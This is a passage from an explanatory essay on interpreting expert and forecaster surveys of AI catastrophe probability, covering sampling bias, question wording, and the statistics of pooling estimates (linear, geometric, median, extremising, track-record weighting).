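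The institute later tested whether longer discussion would bring the two camps closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed. They forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so deep that for at least a million years fewer than a million people remained alive or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave 20% (odds of 1 to 4), while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12% (about 1 to 830). Working together had brought their forecasts very little closer.

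If each side had known facts that the other didn't, sharing them should have closed much of the gap. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from what people assumed before hearing any particular argument, such as how readily the world recovers from shocks or how far to trust a chain of reasoning about something new. The reader cannot check those assumptions either.

The project also shows a weakness of the median. When opinion splits into two camps, the median depends mostly on which camp the organisers invited more of. If every member of each camp had given exactly that camp's figure, a panel of twelve concerned experts and ten sceptics would have a median of 20%. Replacing two of the concerned experts with two more sceptics would lower it to 0.12% without anyone changing their estimate.

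Inviting only successful forecasters wouldn't settle the matter. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. This isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 2.1%, because a takeover needn't kill a tenth of humanity, but some successful forecasters clearly take the risk very seriously.

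### Who enters the field

About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Some of the experts may therefore have been alarmed about AI before they became experts.

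An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people each read one article about AI risk. Afterwards, 550 put the risk at 1%, 250 at 5%, 150 at 20% and 50 at 50%, so the median is 1%. Suppose also that more worried people are more likely to make a career of the subject, so that nobody from the first group does, but 2% of the second, 10% of the third and 20% of the fourth do. The new field has 5 members who say 5%, 15 who say 20% and 10 who say 50%. Its median is 20%, even though its members have learned nothing beyond that one article.

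The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite, and they acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve dedicated work. One critic described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who broadly share a set of ideas, give them memos by the most prominent among them, and then survey them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Another commenter listed several schools of thought about AI risk, including the one around Yudkowsky's institute, and an attendee estimated that roughly half were decently represented. The summit may therefore have had too few sceptics and too few people who think catastrophe is nearly certain.

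Selection can also favour optimists, since people who expect AI to be wonderful have a good reason to build it. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a University College London survey of AI researchers, those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. At the summit, by contrast, people who expected artificial general intelligence sooner had a weak tendency to give higher estimates of the risk.

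The worried specialists may still be right. Someone who studied the evidence and found it alarming would also enter the field, and an outsider could not tell her from someone who was alarmed to begin with. The reader should therefore give the 25% less weight as a measure of what informed people in general think, without dismissing it.

### Who replies

A survey of ordinary AI researchers avoids some of this selection bias, because most of them didn't enter the field to prevent a disaster. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. It got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more.

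Many newspapers shortened this to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. Some questions also required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, answered but regretted it, because the survey emphasised extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually take on work for strangers who email her. She suspected that people who get less email, or are more eager to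 be heard, were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to most of these criticisms in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She writes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they were asked about extinction. On the funders, she writes that money for this work was easy to find, and that much of it was used to pay respondents in order to reduce the bias that worries the critics.

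Her most convincing evidence is that people who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners who rushed to fill in the form can't have produced the figure. But this makes the survey less useful to a reader who wanted to borrow the judgment of people who understand the subject, because a researcher who can't remember ever thinking about the question may be hardly better placed to answer it than the reader is. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which helps a little.

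Grace can't rule out that researchers' opinions affected whether they replied, and Dietterich is an example of someone whose opinion kept him out of the survey. To estimate the possible error roughly, suppose researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest. They would then make up half of the respondents but only a third of everyone AI Impacts contacted. The true median would be below 5%, but it would still be remarkable that a third of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of a permanent disaster.

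A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the University College London survey as probably the largest of AI researchers so far. It was sent to 99,516 people with papers on a preprint server. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Grace gives a rate of 4% for the same survey, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers went into the final analysis. By either count, more than 90% of the people invited didn't take part.

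### What the wording does

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its extinction question. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI, with the same outcome. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so a consistent group could not give it the higher probability. The median was also 5% when the first version was limited to 100 years.

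Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%, which is a good reason to treat the two as the same answer.

The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect when they surveyed the general public. With an ordinary question, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. When respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

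Grace doubts that this undermines her own survey. She argues that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. Her reply is a good one for respondents who already have an opinion, but those without one may take the form as a hint about what a sensible answer looks like. A box marked "%" suggests a whole number, while a list of freak accidents suggests odds of one in millions. Neither hint is evidence about AI, so the lower answer is no more likely to be right. The experiment is mainly a reason to ignore the general public's estimates of extinction risk, and to be somewhat wary of estimates from experts who have never thought about it.

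Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 replies into categories. They chose not to ask for a probability because they think such questions hide the uncertainty and variety in researchers' views, and that asking specifically about extinction leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Another 4% named alignment and control.

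The headline on Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* continues "Our survey suggests not", which claims more than the answers show. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and mass unemployment a 60% chance could reasonably name unemployment as her biggest worry, and the survey could not record her second. The 3% is a share of people, not a probability, although next to LEAP's 5% it would look like another estimate of the same thing.

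The same survey found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. This result is also compatible with serious concern. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits.

Questions about policy have a similar limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A respondent might want a slowdown because she puts the risk of extinction at 40%, because she puts it at 2% and thinks that is far too high, or because she is worried about jobs. The result is important for politics, but the reader can't turn it into a probability of catastrophe.

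A survey's summary can be wrong even when its question is clear. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Someone checked this against the full report and argued that the summary had seriously misreported the answers, and the institute corrected it. Anyone who wanted to combine the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress would naturally have used those two numbers as the weights. It is safer to use the forecasts for rapid progress as a ceiling. The panel's medians then support at most a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, however fast the reader expects AI to advance.

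### Which median answers which question

| Event | Deadline | Who answered | Median | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | LEAP experts | 5% | May–June 2026 |
| | 2100 | four AI models | 12.3% | September 2026 |
| | 2100 | 88 superforecasters | 2.1% | June–October 2022 |
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | tournament experts | 3% | June–October 2022 |
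| | 2100 | tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | June–October 2022 |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | about a quarter of AI Impacts' 2,778 researchers | 5% | autumn 2023 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 summit attendees | 25% | February 2026 |

A reader who wants to know the chance that AI kills everyone has only the two medians from 2022. The people who gave them answered before ChatGPT came out and might give quite different answers now. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Answers can also be older than their publication date suggests. The University College London paper appeared in March 2026, a month after the summit survey, but its respondents had answered more than a year and a half earlier. LEAP's figures are the most recent estimates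 of AI catastrophe from human experts. The institute planned to ask the panel about the benefits of AI next.

The surveys help narrow the wide range left by the nine estimates. The reader started near 95%, which was the highest answer among the summit's 59 attendees, a group selected for taking these dangers seriously. Fifty of them said less than 70%. Even allowing for the missing members of Yudkowsky's circle, near-certainty is a minority view among the people most worried about AI. Huang's 0% is just as unusual, since only seven people in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero.

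The median probability given for a disaster that includes disempowerment is 5% among people who build AI systems and 25% among people who try to make them safe. A reader who cannot judge the arguments needs to decide how much each group's opinion should count before choosing the lower figure because it is a relief, or the higher one because the people who gave it have thought about the danger longest.

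## Averaging probabilities, averaging odds, and taking the median

A reader who counts every expert equally still has to choose how to combine their estimates into a single probability, which statisticians call pooling. Three simple rules are common, and for the same estimates, the highest result can be almost three times the lowest.

This example uses an invented panel of seven people who all answered the same question with the same deadline, so their estimates can be compared without conversion. Their probabilities are 99%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.4%.

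### Three rules on one panel

A linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wn × pn

Each p is one person's credence, and each w is that person's weight. The weights sum to one. If all seven people count equally, each weight is one seventh and the linear pool is the ordinary average, 27.3%.

A geometric pool is the weighted geometric mean of the odds:

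pooled odds = o1^w1 × o2^w2 × … × on^wn

With equal weights, this means multiplying the seven odds together and taking the seventh root. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer and is easier. The panel's log-odds are 4.60, 0, −1.10, −2.20, −2.94, −3.89 and −5.52. Their mean is −1.58, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 4.9, or a probability of 17.1%.

The calculation has to use odds because the geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe may not add up to 100%. For these seven estimates, they are 9.0% and 43.9%, which add up to only 53%. Scaling both up by the same factor until they add up to 100% gives 17.1% again for catastrophe.

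The median is the middle answer, 10%.

Small changes to the panel affect the three rules very differently:

| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 17.1% | 10% |
| 99% removed | 15.4% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 99% becomes 95% | 26.8% | 14.0% | 10% |
| 99% becomes 99.9% | 27.5% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 99% becomes 99.99% | 27.5% | 28.5% | 10% |
| 0.4% becomes one in a million | 27.3% | 5.9% | 10% |
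| 0.4% becomes zero | 27.3% | 0% | 10% |

High estimates dominate the linear pool. The 99% estimate alone contributes 14.1 of the 27.3 percentage points, while the four lowest estimates together contribute 2.5. If those four people had all said zero, the linear pool would still be 24.9%.

Estimates very close to 0 or 1 dominate the geometric pool. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a probability but 2.31 to its log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 91%. Both 95% and 99.99% seemed fair ways to express Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but using the higher figure raises the geometric pool from 14.0% to 28.5%. It raises the linear pool by less than one percentage point.

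Extreme estimates hardly affect the median, but it would also stay at 10% if the three highest estimates were 11%, 12% and 13% instead of 25%, 50% and 99%. The linear pool would then fall to 7.6%.

### What each rule preserves

In a linear pool, the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that event. Statisticians call this property marginalisation. A geometric pool lacks it, so the combined probability can also depend on how finely someone divided the possible outcomes.

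The geometric pool can depend on how a question divides the outcomes, even when nobody's beliefs change. Suppose one person gives 40% to extinction, 10% to disempowerment that people survive, and 50% to neither, while another gives 1%, 9% and 90%. If an interviewer asks only about a catastrophe of either kind, the two people answer 50% and 10%, and the geometric pool is 25%. If the interviewer asks about all three outcomes, pools each one geometrically and scales the results to total 100%, the two kinds of catastrophe add up to 19%. The linear pool is 30% either way.

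Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) rejects averaging log-odds because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100% when they should. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. A commenter replied that one can scale the answers up to a third each. Mennen answered that an event's probability shouldn't rise just because somebody also asked about the others.

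The geometric pool has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose the panel learns a fact that raises everyone's odds of catastrophe fourfold. Pooling their new probabilities gives 45.2%, and so does starting from the old pool of 17.1% and multiplying its odds by four. Such a rule is called externally Bayesian, because to an outsider the group behaves like one person following Bayes' rule.

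The linear pool fails this test badly. Updating the old pool of 27.3% gives 60.1%, but averaging the seven updated credences gives only 42.0%.

Defenders of the linear pool say the mistake is keeping the weights equal after the fact arrives. If the fact had an 80% chance of turning up before a catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise, the person at 99% would have given it a probability of 79%, and the person at 0.4% a probability of 20%. The first person predicted it much better and should gain influence. Multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave the fact, then rescaling the weights to sum to one, brings the average of the new credences to exactly 60.1%. The linear pool can therefore handle new evidence correctly, but only if someone keeps adjusting the weights.

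A credence of zero causes a worse problem for the geometric pool. One person's 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, unless someone else says 100%, in which case the rule gives no answer. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that the rule gives an answer only if at least one outcome has a positive probability from everybody. Huang's 0% would override any number of other estimates below 100%, and the table shows how much the result depends on the small positive figure that replaces it.

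The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares these formal advantages and suggests that they may not be the right basis for choosing a method. The choice depends more on where the experts' numbers came from.

### Where the numbers came from

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various pooling rules give exactly the right probability, and check the results by simulation. They imagine a claim about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. The claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and each city is equally likely to be meant. The right answer is the average, 55%, because only one of the two numbers applies.

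Averaging doesn't work when the estimates rest on independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and one studies an image while the other studies a text. Each ends at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so the right answer is 94%, which no average could produce because it is higher than either person's estimate.

The geometric pool is exactly right when both people are reporting the same evidence. It is also right when two people have independent evidence but each has overstated their log-odds by a factor of two, because averaging halves the sum of their log-odds and cancels the exaggeration.

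In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, you toss a coin of unknown bias 100 times and see 70 heads, and a friend tosses it another 100 times and sees 30. Each of you now has a distribution of credences over the possible biases. The linear pool of those distributions has two peaks, around 70% and 30%, although the combined tosses point to 50%. The geometric pool has a single peak at 50%, but it understates the strength of the evidence because it is as wide as if you had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses rather than 100 in 200.

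A p(doom) is closer to a prediction about a single toss than to a spread over possible biases, so this result in favor of the geometric pool may not apply to it. Pettigrew and Weisberg find that plain averaging does well for single-toss predictions. Suppose you see 10 heads in 100 tosses and your friend sees 30 in another 100, and neither of you had any initial view about the bias. Your predictions for the next toss are 10.8% and 30.4%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say 20.3%. The average of your predictions, 20.6%, is closer to that than their geometric pool, 18.7%.

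Both of you started with the same beliefs about the coin. If people start with different beliefs, a geometric pool of their spreads mixes those beliefs as well as their evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that someone might want another person's evidence without their starting assumptions. This is a serious problem for AI, where different starting assumptions seem to explain much of the disagreement.

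Sometimes no average of the estimates is right. Suppose three players are dealt one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Each player sees only her own card. The first player says the third has a 50% chance of winning, so the first doesn't hold the king. The second player also says 50%, so she doesn't hold it either. The third player is therefore certain to win, but any average of the two estimates is 50%. Getting the right answer requires knowing how the players arrived at their numbers.

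### The dispute between Sevilla and Mennen

Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, recommends the geometric pool as the default, partly because a linear pool wastes information from extreme estimates. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% probability and an insider gives it 0.1%. Their average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider said 0.01%. The same change would lower the geometric pool from 1.04% to 0.33%. If the insider is well informed, the pooled estimate should respond to that change.

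Sevilla's other main reason is that the geometric pool has done better in practice. In a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, about 1,300 forecasters answered 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric pool beat both the average and the median. In another test, on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the average had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric pool 0.130. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

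A commenter on Mennen's post wrote that averaging log-odds and taking the median both "far outperform taking a mean". The Metaculus gap is consistent with the direction of that claim but is too small to support "far". The gap may also have little to do with the merits of geometric pooling. Geometric pools tend to be further from 50% than linear ones, and Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident, so any rule that moved their forecasts away from 50% would have scored better. This evidence is of little help on a question where nobody has a track record and estimates differ by factors of a hundred.

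Mennen defends averaging with a simple case. Suppose one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing useful, and you have no idea which expert that is. You should then average their probabilities, for the same reason that the average was right for the two Cambridges. Mennen accepts that other situations call for other rules, including multiplying odds when the evidence is independent, but thinks averaging is the better quick rule when you know little about where the numbers came from.

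Mennen also doubts that extreme estimates contain more information than moderate ones. Suppose two people predict the next twenty tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second person claims to know much more about the coin, even though 10% is a far less extreme estimate. If such catastrophes are very unlikely before anyone looks at the evidence, someone who gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance also claims to have learned more than someone who gives it 0.4%.

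A different commenter built a simulation in which extreme estimates were better. All the experts watched the same stream of information, but each stopped at a random moment. Those who had watched longer tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging the log-odds beat averaging the probabilities. Mennen at first thought the simulated experts were overconfident, then accepted that they were not. The commenter cautioned that you can always invent an example in which a given method looks good.

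In one example, two surveyors estimate the chance that a rented room will collapse tonight. One says 50% and the other says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds gives about one in three million, which would make the room seem safe to sleep in. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, a risk that would lead almost anyone to sleep elsewhere. If exactly one surveyor is right and you can't tell which, the average probability is correct, and it stays at about 25% however small the lower estimate is.

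This example is unrealistic because real surveyors don't give such numbers. Almost no rented room has a 50% chance of falling down tonight, and no building has a risk as low as one in ten trillion. A sensible guest would distrust both surveyors and consider how often rented rooms collapse instead. The reader can't do the same when experts' figures for AI seem absurd, because there is no comparable record for AI.

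Averaging probabilities can look just as foolish. In another reply to Mennen, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in a hundred million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Now suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people say one in a hundred million, based on how rare a sequence of that length should be. The tenth says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every variant of the virus that causes Covid. These are the same ten estimates as in the lottery example, but here the tenth person is right instead of the other nine.

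Sevilla allows exceptions. He would average probabilities that come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and would use something like the median when there are badly calibrated outliers that he can't remove. Mennen accepts that averaging can be wrong. They disagree more about what to assume by default than about what to do once the situation is well described.

### Which description fits disagreement about AI

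The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, and they barely changed their estimates after sharing their evidence. They are probably using different models of how the world works, and they can't both be roughly right.

The linear pool fits that situation better than the geometric pool. If the reader gives the two camps equal weight, the linear pool is 10.1%, which reflects an even chance that the concerned camp is right and the risk is about 20%. The geometric pool is 1.7%. To adopt that figure, the reader would need a reason to think the truth lies between the camps in log-odds, and there is no such reason in either camp's account of the world.

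But the assumption that exactly one expert is right fits the seven-person panel less well. The people who say 5% and 10% may have nearly the same view of the world and differ only in how they turn it into a number. All seven could also be wrong. And in an equal-weight linear pool, the person at 99% has a one-in-seven chance of being the one to follow. A reader who thinks that is too high should lower that person's weight openly, because switching to the geometric pool to get a lower answer would hide that decision.

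The linear pool also has a practical drawback, which is that a single person at 99% keeps the average above 14%, whatever the other six say. A confident optimist has much less influence, since replacing the panel's 10% estimate with zero would lower the average by only 1.4 percentage points. Anyone who wanted to influence a reader using this rule would therefore do best to overstate the risk.

The geometric pool gives a lot of influence to anyone who states a probability very close to 0% or 100%. The extra decimals in such an estimate deserve the least trust, because no realistic track record could test them. The reader can limit this influence by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. The panel's geometric pool is then 19.0%, and it stays there if the lowest estimate changes from 0.4% to one in a million. But she has to choose the limits herself, and they affect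 the answer.

The median protects the reader from exaggeration in both directions, but it ignores how far the other estimates are from the middle, which can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a precaution takes 10 units of money or effort and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the catastrophe happened. It is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 20%. The panel's linear pool, at 27.3%, is above that threshold, while the geometric pool and the median are below it. If a minority of the panel has good reasons for very high estimates, using the median would lead the reader to skip a worthwhile precaution. The linear pool would lead her to take one she didn't need if that minority is mistaken.

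She can calculate all three. If they fall on the same side of her threshold for acting, she doesn't need to choose between them. If they don't, the average of the probabilities is the better guide, provided she thinks the most extreme expert is as likely to be right as that expert's weight in the average implies. One of Mennen's better arguments for averaging probabilities is that the expected costs and benefits of an action depend on the probability itself, not on its logarithm.

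The result also depends on whether the reader pools the estimates before or after converting them to a common deadline. Suppose two people give 10% and 50% for the next ten years. Their average is 30%. If the reader converts each figure to a constant yearly risk, averages those and compounds the result over ten years, she gets 32.6%. She should therefore convert everyone's estimate to the deadline she cares about before she pools them.

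### Extremising

All three rules give an answer somewhere between the lowest estimate and the highest. But two people with independent evidence who each say 80% can together justify 94%. Extremising tries to recover this lost strength by moving a pooled estimate further from 50%, or from a base rate. The usual version multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than one:

extremised log-odds = factor × pooled log-odds

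Multiplying the panel's log odds of −1.58 by 1.5 gives −2.37, which lowers the probability from 17.1% to 8.6%. A frightened reader could halve her estimate this way, so she should be careful about her reasons for doing so.

The studies that Tammet and colleagues cite found that the method worked in forecasting tournaments. Satopää and colleagues found that the best factors ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9, but they chose them after seeing how the questions had turned out. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 made the geometric pool slightly worse, while 1.5 improved it on a set of recent questions. The right factor depends on how timid the forecasters are, and Metaculus forecasters became much less timid after 2020. If a group's forecasts are imperfectly calibrated, there is nearly always some factor that would have improved its past forecasts.

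Multiplying the log-odds also assumes that people would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. An estimate of 17% then means that the panel's evidence points against catastrophe, so combining it should lower the estimate further. If people would have started at 1%, the same 17% means that their evidence points strongly towards catastrophe, so combining it should raise the estimate.

Mennen gives an example in which the right combined estimate depends on where the experts started. Two experts gather independent evidence, and both arrive at 25%. The combined estimate should be 10% if they both started at 50%, and 50% if they both started at 10%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with higher probabilities. Two people start at 80%, or odds of 4, and independent evidence takes each of them to odds of 8. The correct combined odds are 16, or 94.1%. Multiplying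 8 by 8 gives odds of 64, or 98.5%, because it counts the starting odds twice.

To extremise from a starting point other than 50%, the reader takes the distance in log-odds between the starting point and the pool, multiplies it by the factor, and adds it back to the starting point. With the same panel and the same factor of 1.5, the results are:

| Credence before any evidence | Extremised estimate |
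|---|---|
| 50% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 21.9% |
| 1% | 48.2% |

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that averaging the forecasts and then moving the average away from the starting point by a constant factor gives a better guarantee of accuracy than averaging alone. Their result requires each additional expert to add less than the one before. The card game breaks this condition because the second player's estimate is decisive only when combined with the first. The result also requires the person doing the averaging to know the starting point. Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, which discusses an application of their work, includes a warning that moving away from even odds shouldn't work well when the common starting point is far from even.

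For a question that comes up every year, she could use how often the answer has been yes as a starting point. For AI catastrophe, there is no agreed starting point. Someone who thinks of how rarely any technology has threatened the whole species might choose 1% or far less, while someone who thinks first of what happens when a more capable species arrives might choose 50%. Much of the experts' disagreement is about this choice, and she has no way to settle it. Many of them have also read the same books and discussed the same arguments, so their evidence is far from independent. For both reasons, she should leave extremising out.

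### A headline that depended on the mean

In 2022 a charitable fund called the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its forecasts about AI. A health economist's essay put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, about a tenth of the fund's own estimate. The figure came from a survey in which nearly every respondent thought the overall risk was higher than 1.6%.

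The essay used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, aligning those systems must be hard, and misbehaving systems must gain enough power to disempower humanity. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. A computer then simulated 5,000 forecasters, each time picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the six answers together.

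Multiplying the answers produces many very low results, because one low answer makes the product small and a high answer elsewhere can't offset it. Five answers of 60% and one of 10% give 0.8%, and changing one of the 60% answers to 100% raises the result only to 1.3%. About half of the imaginary forecasters had results below 3%, while around one in twenty had results of 50% or more.

The author summarised these results with the geometric mean of the odds and got 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.6%. In reply to a question, the author also calculated what happens if each respondent keeps their own six answers:

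| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The choice of mean changes the answer by a factor of six or more, while the mixing changes it by less than a factor of two. Readers of the essay objected to both the choice of mean and the mixing.

Several people pointed out that the 1.6% conflicts with the essay's own results. The author had described the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, and in 7.6% of them the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least about 2.7 percentage points, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. If someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether you face a 1% risk or a 49% risk, your risk is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which is the wrong number to bet on. The author replied that both means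 were defensible summaries of what people had said. That is reasonable for a collection of opinions, but it doesn't work for possible worlds with known chances.

The objection to mixing is that people are often optimistic or pessimistic about every step. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million, Bjorn's is 94%, and their average is 47%. If a computer creates imaginary forecasters by picking each step's answer at random from Aida or Bjorn, their average estimate is only 2.6%, because nearly all of them get a few of Aida's low answers. In the real survey, the answers were only weakly related from step to step, so mixing had a smaller effect, though it still nearly halved the arithmetic mean.

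Other readers questioned the model because a chain of steps that must all happen tends to produce low probabilities, particularly when people hesitate to put any step near 100%. A model with several separate routes to disaster would tend to produce high ones for a similar reason. The author agreed that comparing different models would need another essay.

At a reader's suggestion, the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step and reran the simulation. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. A few very low answers had therefore caused most of the striking drop reported in the essay.

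The author cared more about the spread behind the 1.6% than about the figure itself, and argued that the risk in our world is probably either very low or very high, so finding out which would be very valuable. Most of the objections don't undermine that argument. But someone who has to make a decision before anyone finds out, such as whether to keep paying into a pension, needs the average over both kinds of world, which in this survey was between 9.6% and 17.3%.

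## Giving more weight to people with better past forecasts

The averages so far gave everyone equal weight, which is hard to defend when some people have better forecasting records than others. A reader who can't judge the arguments can still compare people's past predictions with what happened. If some people have regularly predicted the next step in AI correctly, it seems reasonable to trust them more about later steps.

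The rule is to multiply each source's weight by the probability that source gave to what then happened, and to rescale the results so that they sum to one:

new weight = old weight × probability given to the outcome / total of these products for all sources

Suppose two forecasters start with half the weight each, and one gave an 80% chance of rain while the other gave 40%. If it rains, multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to rain produces 0.4 and 0.2, so the new weights are two thirds and one third. If it stays dry, they gave that outcome 20% and 60%, so the new weights are one quarter and three quarters. This is the same adjustment that let the linear pool handle new evidence correctly.

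Under this rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens permanently loses all influence. Small advantages in accuracy also quickly become large differences in weight. If one forecaster gives 60% to every outcome that occurs and another gives 50%, twenty questions raise the first one's weight from a half to more than 97%. That shift is correct if one of them has the right picture of the world and the reader wants to know which. It is too large if both are partly wrong, or if the twenty questions were versions of the same question.

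### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a more cautious method called the classical model. Analysts have used it for problems with little data, such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Before asking about the unknown quantity, the analyst asks each expert test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.

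The model then scores each expert's calibration and information. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of twenty test answers should fall below her range, nine between the bottom of the range and her median, nine between her median and the top, and one above. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrow. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. An expert therefore can't gain weight by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the answer, or narrow ranges that usually miss it.

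Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. The true answers to the main questions in such studies rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and information. The gain came from much narrower ranges, but calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weighting.

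Those results support the method when the test questions resemble the question being forecast. No AI catastrophe has killed a tenth of humanity, so there are no past cases to use as test questions. The closest substitutes are questions about AI progress over a few years, and some of those asked in the 2022 tournament now have answers.

### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

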